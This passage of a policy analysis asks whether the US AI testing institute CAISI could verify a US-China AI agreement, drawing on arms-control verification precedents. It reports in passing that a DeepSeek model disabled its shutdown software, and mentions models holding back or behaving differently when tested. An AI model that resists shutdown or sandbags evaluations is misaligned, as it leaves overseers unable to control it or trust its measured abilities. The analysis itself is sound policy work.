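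An evaluator can also mislead without publishing anything false. If CAISI's tests were as accurate as the neutral evaluator's, but officials withheld every result favourable to the rival, readers could still be 90% confident in a published report of "worse". But someone who knew that CAISI had tested a model and then published nothing should be 90% confident that the rival did better. Most readers do not know which models CAISI has tested, so they could not draw that conclusion. The reports of blocked publications therefore damage CAISI as a future verifier more than a disputed score does, because outsiders can often check a score.

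The claim that CAISI's publications are partisan is thus well supported for the 2025 press release and the political test. It is much weaker for the 2026 technical reports, though outsiders can judge only the ones CAISI released.

### What Beijing has said

No direct official Chinese reply to any of CAISI's reports is known, although one may exist in Chinese. Chinese officials and analysts have mostly responded to other American claims about Chinese AI.

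The earliest response came in February 2025, months before CAISI's first report. When asked about the worldwide attention to DeepSeek, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the country opposed drawing ideological lines, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025).

*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* was the Chinese government's first direct response to the July 2026 accusation that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from American models' outputs. According to a summary by the statement's translators at Georgetown University, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The statement concerned distillation, not Kimi K3's test results.

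The state-run Global Times quoted Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, as blaming the accusations on American anxiety and a "technological hegemony mindset" (*US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*, 2026). The same article reported that evaluations had placed Kimi K3 close to the world's leading closed models. State media are evidently willing to cite evaluations of Chinese models, at least favourable ones.

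The most detailed response followed the advisory from the three US security agencies in September. The agencies had written that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry replied that Washington "politicizes and instrumentalizes" a normal technical and commercial practice, in the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It accused the United States of a double standard, because American developers had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models too. It also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of trying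 to suppress competition.

Beijing could object to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on three grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned CAISI's technical comparison of American and Chinese models into a political claim. CAISI put the same political questions to models from both countries, but all the questions concerned China, which Beijing could call a double standard. CAISI also works closely with American developers and belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes their exports. Beijing would therefore probably refuse to let CAISI verify an agreement alone.

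But the Commerce Ministry also said China was willing to hold government-to-government talks on AI "on the basis of equality and mutual benefit". This suggests Beijing might accept some form of mutual scrutiny, though diplomats often use such phrases without offering anything specific. The lack of an official reply to CAISI is hard to interpret, because Chinese officials may have found nothing to dispute or may not have thought the reports important enough to answer.

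### Whether a verifier needs China's acceptance

One objection is that verification does not require anyone's acceptance. ISO/IEC defines it as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements", without mentioning consent. If an agreement banned open-weight models above a certain level of hacking ability, CAISI could download a Chinese model and test it even if Beijing objected.

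Such a test could inform Washington and perhaps persuade other governments, but it could not settle a dispute with China unless China had agreed to consider the result. CAISI would also need China's cooperation to test a model whose weights were not public. The premise is therefore correct for a verifier that both countries have agreed on, although each country could still gather evidence for itself.

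A better objection is that China could accept CAISI's work without believing that CAISI is impartial. Laboratories already have a method for this, which ISO/IEC calls interlaboratory comparison, in which two or more laboratories test the same or similar items under conditions set in advance. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each download GLM-5.2, run the same hacking tasks with the same token budget, and exchange complete records of the attempts. If the scores differed, both sides could look for the cause in the records without having to trust each other's motives.

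This would be harder for the most capable American models, which are mostly closed. A Chinese laboratory lacks CAISI's access to versions without system-level safeguards, so China would have to trust CAISI's figures or persuade the United States to open the models to inspection. Even so, the objection shows that the argument for disqualification is incomplete. China has to accept the arrangement, but it can do so without regarding every participant as neutral. Rival states have verified agreements without a neutral party before.

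### Whether a reputation can recover

CAISI's short history is a reason to doubt that reputations last. It went from joint safety tests with Britain to assessments of "adversary" AI in well under two years, and had several leaders in 2026 alone. If the institution can change so quickly, Beijing has little reason to judge it for long by what it published in 2025.

But the press release is still public, and Chinese negotiators could quote Lutnick's words at any future meeting. Frequent changes at CAISI could also make Beijing more cautious, since even if it became impartial, it might not stay that way.

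The numbers from the worked example show how a reputation could recover. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that CAISI behaves like the neutral evaluator and an 80% chance that it behaves like the partisan one. CAISI then reports that a Chinese model is better, which Beijing knows from its own tests to be true. The neutral evaluator would report this in 90% of such cases and the partisan one in 40%. Beijing's estimate of the chance that CAISI is neutral should therefore rise from 20% to 36%, and to 74% after three such reports.

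Suppose CAISI then wrongly reports that a better Chinese model is worse. The neutral evaluator would make this mistake in 10% of cases and the partisan one in 60%, so the chance that CAISI is neutral falls from 74% to 32%, lower than it was after the first accurate report.

A partisan reputation can therefore fade, but an institute needs several accurate reports to make up for one false one. The calculation also assumes that CAISI remains the same kind of institution. A new secretary or director would give Beijing a reason to doubt whether the earlier reports were still a good guide. CAISI's favourable findings on Chinese models have probably helped its reputation, but less than they would have under stable leadership.

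### The same table from a neutral institute

To help separate the effect of publishing from the effect of CAISI's position, we can imagine that an institute in a country outside the rivalry had published the same table of DeepSeek results in September 2025, without a minister's statement.

Most of the table would have been just as informative. V3.1 would still have trailed the best American model in software engineering and hacking, and R1-0528 would still have been easy to hijack. Beijing would have found it harder to dismiss these results as American politics. DeepSeek might have treated them as a list of problems to fix, which would have helped its customers.

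If a neutral institute had published the same evaluation without Lutnick's statement, the choice of questions would still have made the political results look strange. Readers would have asked why the institute had put 190 questions about China to the models and none about the United States. CAISI asked them because of the instruction in the AI Action Plan.

If the neutral institute had instead published a balanced set of tests, but its own minister had announced that American AI "dominates", Beijing would have had good reason to doubt the institute's neutrality. Such a statement can damage an evaluator's credibility even when its tests are sound.

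Fangcun AI's tests of a DeepSeek model in October 2026 are close to a real version of the experiment. Fangcun found that the model often disabled the software that was about to shut it down. This finding was as unflattering as much of what CAISI had reported, but Fangcun is in Beijing, so it would be hard to call its report an American attack on a Chinese company. Publishing bad news about a Chinese model does not by itself make an evaluator partisan.

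The experiment therefore counts against the broad claim that publishing rival assessments disqualifies an evaluator. CAISI's problems come from its mandate, the one-sided questions that followed from it, and the Commerce Secretary's use of the results. They are serious enough to rule CAISI out as the sole verifier of an agreement with China, but not as the American participant in an arrangement where China can check its work.

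A neutral institute might not get the same access to American models as CAISI. Developers gave CAISI versions of their models without system-level safeguards, but they might refuse to give these to a foreign body. A verifier acceptable to China would also have to be acceptable to OpenAI and Anthropic, unless the American government compelled them to cooperate.

### Whether publishing prepares an evaluator for verification

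One can also argue that publishing assessments makes an evaluator a better candidate, because it builds skill and leaves a record. A neutral evaluator is of little use if it is unskilled. Suppose a neutral but unskilled institute reports that the rival is worse in 60% of the cases where this is true and 40% of the cases where it is false. Its report raises belief that the rival is worse from 50% to only 60%, slightly less than the skilled but partisan evaluator's report does in the worked example.

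Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. They could not have noticed that GLM-5.2 had two different scores on ExploitBench unless both had been public. NIST had described what the political test measured, so Hartford could point out that it lacked American narratives. China would have no way of knowing how good an evaluator that worked in secret was.

CAISI could make more of this advantage by giving developers a formal way to dispute its findings. According to NATA, inspection bodies must publish a description of their complaints process under the 2026 inspection standard. People who were not involved in the matter must decide each complaint or review the decision. Z.ai could use such a process to challenge its PortBench score, and a third party could inspect the private tasks on Z.ai's behalf. The record of complaints would show China how CAISI responds when a Chinese company accuses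 it of a mistake.

The skills CAISI has gained by testing published weights would cover only part of a verifier's work. A model's score does not show how much computing power its developer used to train it, or whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model. An agreement might limit training compute or unreleased models, and checking compliance would require access to data centres and company records.

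CAISI's published record also doesn't show what it would do in the case that would worry China most, where it found an American company breaking an agreement and the Commerce Secretary wanted to keep the finding quiet. Its assessments of Chinese models include American models mainly for comparison. CAISI could provide better evidence by publishing equally detailed assessments of new American models, including results unwelcome to their developers and the secretary.

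## How rival states have verified each other and what could apply to AI testing

Rival states have checked each other's promises about weapons in three main ways: by inspecting each other, by accepting inspections from a neutral body, and by setting up a body that collects and analyses data but leaves each government to decide what the data prove. In AI testing, CAISI would be an inspector under the first arrangement. Under the second, the neutral body might borrow CAISI's methods or staff, though borrowing staff has caused trouble before. Under the third, CAISI would supply measurements.

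### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither could measure explosions at the other's test sites, so each estimated yields from distant seismic sensors. Seismologists use a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

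where m is the magnitude of the tremor, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. The constant a depends on the rock. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger from abroad than an American one of the same size.

Suppose b is 0.75 and an analyst uses a value of a that is 0.3 too low. The estimate of log₁₀ Y will be 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 too high, so the estimated yield will be 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the true one. A 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 375 kilotons. American analysts corrected for the rock but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that Soviet testing was a "likely violation" of the limit. Several seismologists disputed this finding.

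The two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. A Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans' preferred method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed more of the cable as it spread, and the team could calculate the yield from how quickly the cable shortened. The host also measured its own explosion, so both sides had figures for the same event and could use them to calibrate their seismic estimates.

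The experiment's purpose was to try out methods, so it did not settle whether the Soviet Union had cheated in earlier years. In June 1990 the two countries signed a protocol that let each measure the other's larger tests on site, and the treaty entered into force that December. *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), edited by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, traces years of cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories back to the experiment.

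Many of the scientists came from laboratories that designed one side's nuclear weapons, so their mandates were at least as partisan as CAISI's. Their governments accepted the measurements because each side had its own people and instruments at the other's explosion.

### Inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was supposed to be neutral. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq accepted the inspections after losing the war, so it consented much less freely than the Soviet Union had in 1988.

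UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and its investigations helped expose a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. But it depended on national governments, which lent it many of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries. The United States also supplied intelligence and flew U-2 spy planes for it.

Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for spying. According to The Washington Post, American agents had put eavesdropping equipment into UNSCOM's monitoring system without the commission's knowledge. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss. The reports did not cause the end of inspections, because the inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let UNSCOM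 return.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC a year later. Resolution 1284 required the new staff to be international civil servants, who may not take instructions from their own governments. UNMOVIC's first head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return.

An international AI inspectorate would also be tempted to borrow staff, since few people outside the companies and government institutes have experience testing frontier models. If CAISI lent it staff, China could point out that CAISI also has a duty to work with the US Intelligence Community. One remedy, based on UNMOVIC's rules, is for the inspectorate to employ the testers itself and forbid them to report to the US government.

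### A data centre that leaves the verdict to governments

The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty avoids much of this problem by not issuing verdicts. Its planned monitoring network has 337 facilities, including seismic stations, underwater microphones and detectors of radioactive particles. The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software and analysts look for events and estimate when and where they happened. The centre then sends the results to the member states.

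The treaty's protocol says that these results are "without prejudice to final judgements", which remain the responsibility of the states. The centre also uses standard criteria to filter out events that look like earthquakes, but governments can ask it to apply their own instead. When North Korea tested a bomb in September 2017, the organisation reported the location and strength of the tremor. Governments drew their own conclusions, partly from North Korea's announcement.

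The United States and China both host monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although both have signed but not ratified it and it is not yet in force. China has also admitted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but has never agreed to mutual nuclear inspections with the United States. This record suggests that Beijing might accept a shared body for AI data more easily than American inspectors, although hosting a seismic station reveals far less than opening a data centre.

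### Publishing accusations while inspecting

The US State Department reports to Congress every year on whether other countries are keeping arms control agreements. These reports resemble assessments of rivals' AI models in one respect, which is that the United States publishes them without the rival's permission. Publishing them has not stopped the United States from taking part in verification with rivals. The Soviet Union admitted American scientists to its nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk four years after the United States had accused it of a likely violation.

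Published findings and inspections also coexisted for most of the life of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that was in force from 2011 to February 2026 and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The State Department continued to publish its findings while inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department, visited Russian bases. The pandemic interrupted the inspections in 2020, and Russia later refused to resume them, citing sanctions and American support for Ukraine. The State Department declared Russia in breach in January 2023, after the refusal, so that finding cannot have caused it.

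This is good evidence against the claim that accusing a rival disqualifies a country from inspecting it, but it supports CAISI less directly. The State Department judged Russia against rules that Russia had accepted, and Russia could respond in a joint commission that met in private. Z.ai and DeepSeek have accepted no such rules and have no equivalent forum. The State Department also wrote the reports but did not carry out the inspections, whereas CAISI would do both unless the government separated the two jobs.

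Russia allowed the inspections mainly because it could inspect American bases in return. A Chinese laboratory has no comparable access to American models, so China will probably see CAISI's work as surveillance, even if the scores are accurate.

### What open weights make possible

Arms control has long relied on evidence that each country can collect without entering the other's territory. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verify compliance by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

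CAISI did not need consent from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, to download its model and test it in an American laboratory, just as an American satellite did not need Soviet consent to photograph a missile silo. An AI agreement could add a promise of non-interference, with each country agreeing not to stop the other's evaluators from downloading published weights and not to train models to behave differently when those evaluators test them.

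Outsiders cannot examine closed models this way. China can test a model through its public service where it has access, but only with the filters on and for as long as the developer allows. It cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Foreign sensors can detect seismic waves from a nuclear test without the testing country's consent, but a training run in a closed data centre sends out no comparable signal of what the model can do.

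The asymmetry could also reward secrecy. If evaluators can easily catch a breach in an open-weight model but not in a closed one, a developer near the limit has a reason to stop publishing its weights. An agreement that relied only on testing downloaded models would put most of the burden on China at first, and might then lead Chinese companies to adopt the American practice of keeping weights closed.

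### Why a score does not establish compliance

A test result is evidence of a breach only if there is a rule to compare it with, and small differences in method can then determine whether the result shows a breach. Suppose the two countries agreed not to publish the weights of any model that scored above 23% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's V8 software. CAISI's own report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, which would have allowed publication, but its joint assessment with UK AISI scored the model at 24.4%, which would have made publication a breach.

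The parties would first have to agree on the test set-up, including the token budget, the number of messages and the version of the weights. They would also need a margin for error. If a breach meant scoring more than two standard errors above the limit, and the standard error was 0.9 points, a model would have to score above 24.8%. Neither result for GLM-5.2 would then count as a breach. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came with a similar allowance, an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

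A high score is also stronger evidence than a low one, because it shows that the model can do at least that well under the agreed conditions. A model that captures only 20% of the flags might do better with different prompts or a larger budget, or it might have recognised the test and held back. The developer might also have a stronger model that nobody has tested. CAISI's current methods are therefore better at showing that a published model has crossed a limit than at showing that a country has stayed within it.

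### What research on AI verification asks of evaluators

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements mostly focus on methods other than testing finished models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

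None of the six approaches is a benchmark, but the paper's leading example still requires evaluators. In that example, states want to confirm that companies widely deploy powerful models only after someone has evaluated the risks and judged them manageable. An institute like CAISI could do the evaluation. Evidence from chips or people would then have to show that the company deployed the same model and did not deploy another one untested.

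A limit on the computing power used to train models could leave CAISI with little to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China adopt such a limit. Inspectors would mainly need to find and monitor chips, and CAISI's experience with hacking tests or jailbreaks would not help them do that.

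Scher and Thiergart (2025) are more optimistic about what governments could do with existing tools. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they acknowledge that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. This is technically plausible but would be hard to agree politically, because inspectors would enter buildings that hold some of the most valuable trade secrets in either country.

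Rivals may find it easier to share work on the methods themselves. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Each side can learn from a protocol how the other intends to measure a model, without learning how to build one.

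### The network of government evaluators

Government evaluators already have a forum for agreeing on protocols. They launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 to see whether they could get consistent results.

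China is not among the network's ten members, but it has a possible counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese research institutions formed in early 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as mainly representing China in discussions abroad. One of its members, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, is a more likely partner for testing.

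The network could admit a Chinese institute or run a single exercise with one. Either would give China a say in methods that it can otherwise only accept or reject. But members also share knowledge about how to test for dangerous abilities, and some governments that accuse China of hacking them would hesitate to discuss with it how to test models' hacking abilities. The network cannot inspect anyone, so even full membership would not involve China in verification.

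### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said the two governments had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" intended particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Because that aim concerns third parties, it would not necessarily require either government to verify anything about the other.

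The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in New York in September. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to a Commerce Ministry statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Economic officials, rather than the heads of testing institutes, therefore speak for each side on AI.

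At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi made the dialogue official and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The statements match closely, apart from the American use of "Super Intelligence", and limit the dialogue to exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions testing or verification.

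#### The incident channel

Neither side has said publicly what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff each end of the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

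Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Technical staff would have to handle the reports, and Triolo suggested they could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

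CAISI is an obvious candidate to handle notifications on the American side, because it knows the companies and can judge whether an agent could have acted as reported. The job would also test its impartiality more fairly than another assessment of a Chinese model, because if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, CAISI staff would have to help tell Beijing something embarrassing to their own country. Even with a notification channel, Beijing would still depend on what Washington chose to report.

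#### Bessent's statement on testing

In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CAISI runs such tests in the United States, so it would be strange to hold the exchange without it.

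Exchanging testing practices falls well short of exchanging results. American officials could explain how CAISI sets token budgets without giving China access to any American model. But the Joint Verification Experiment also began with methods, and evaluators who agree on how to run a test can at least tell whether a later disagreement is about the model or about how it was measured.

#### What the Shenzhen summit settled

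Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation in several fields, including "super intelligence". They also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. The account does not mention testing models.

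Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

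CAISI's tests could not verify this promise. A benchmark can measure whether a model chooses good targets, but not whether an officer approved the strike or merely pressed a button. Checking that would require access to military procedures and records, which neither country is likely to offer.

Trump also told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Verifiers cannot check compliance with limits that have not been defined. VOA reported that at the same summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out a strong international inspectorate while he is president.

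Bessent remains the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and He Lifeng is his counterpart. Both attended the Shenzhen meeting, as did Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists both delegations, and nobody listed heads an AI testing body. Having Bessent in charge might make it easier to give CAISI a role, since Lutnick's remarks about DeepSeek would be less prominent. But in the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to stay ahead of them.

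The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Expectations were modest, and Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An exchange of methods is therefore more relevant than a plan for inspections, because the exchange does not depend on a treaty.

### Three arrangements for CAISI

CAISI could contribute to verification in at least three ways, which differ in how much they ask China to trust the United States.

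| Arrangement | Closest precedent | CAISI's part | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate treaty unit | US arms inspectors, who did not write the compliance reports | Provides methods and training | The unit could withhold findings against American companies |
| Joint test protocol | The 1988 nuclear experiment | Tests both countries' models alongside a Chinese laboratory | A company could present a different model from the one it uses |
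| Data for a third body | The International Data Centre | Sends complete test records | The records could be incomplete, and governments could still disagree about them |

#### A separate treaty unit

Congress or the president could create a unit, with its own staff and budget, that would test models only under an agreement. CAISI would continue to assess Chinese models for American readers. The new unit would have no duty to promote American technology, and a law could require it to send every finding to both governments within, say, 30 days.

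This would resemble the division between the State Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Placing the unit outside the Commerce Department would also remove it from Lutnick's control. This arrangement would be the easiest to set up because the United States could do it alone.

It would do the least for China, because the unit would still be American and only it would see the closed American models without their filters. If the unit reported that every American company had complied, Beijing could not tell whether the report left something out. Arms inspections between the United States and Russia avoided this problem because Russia sent its own inspectors to American bases.

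#### A jointly agreed protocol

CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could instead run an interlaboratory comparison, using one protocol to test models from both countries. They could start with two open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, before testing anything more sensitive.

The comparison needs a limit on how far apart the laboratories' scores can be. If each score has the standard error that CAISI reported for GLM-5.2, two laboratories using the same set-up should get scores within about 2.5 points of each other 95% of the time. The two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 are 3.0 points apart, which would exceed that limit, so the laboratories would have to find the cause before continuing.

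Visiting teams could test closed models on site, much as American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. Chinese evaluators would bring their tasks to an American facility, watch the model attempt them and leave with the scores but not the weights. American evaluators would do the same in China with unreleased Chinese models. The hosts could inspect the visitors' software beforehand, just as a country would want to inspect foreign instruments before allowing them at a nuclear test.

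Inspecting the software could reveal the tasks, and a developer could then train its model on them. To prevent this, the visitors would need to draw a few tasks at random from a large pool at the last moment and prepare new tasks after each visit, which is expensive but possible.

Substitution is harder to prevent. In Nevada, the Soviet team could be sure that it was measuring the explosion in front of it. A visiting evaluator cannot tell from a model's answers whether the company has a stronger version on other machines, or whether it will release the same model it has shown. A cryptographic hash of the weights would identify the tested model, but someone would still have to check which weights the company's computers were running. The chip-based approaches of Baker and colleagues are meant to solve this problem. Until they work, the protocol would cover only the models that each side chose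 to show.

#### Handing data to a third body

CAISI and its Chinese counterpart could also send their results to a body in a third country. For each test, the body would receive the settings, the hash of the weights and a complete record of the model's attempts. It would recalculate the scores by a standard method and send the same results to both governments, which would decide for themselves whether anyone had broken the agreement.

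The body would not have to trust CAISI's calculations or its choice of which results to publicize. It could also rerun the tests on open-weight models. Singapore might be able to host it, since its institute has experience with joint testing and the country has good relations with both powers. The network of government evaluators would be less suitable as a host while it excludes China.

For closed models, though, the third body would know only what the two institutes sent. The International Data Centre receives readings from many stations, so a government that tampered with one would struggle to hide an explosion from the rest. The third body would have only one source for an unreleased American model. CAISI could leave out a test, and a Chinese laboratory could do the same. The records would also contain working attacks on real software, so the body would need security that both governments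 trusted.

Leaving the verdict to governments would make the arrangement easier to accept but would leave disputes unresolved. The United States and China could look at the same score and disagree about whether the model had broken the rule.

Of the three, the joint protocol has the most practical first step. Testing two open-weight models would require no treaty, no access to company secrets and no agreement about whether CAISI is impartial. If Bessent and He Lifeng brought the evaluators into the talks, the test would fit within the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described.
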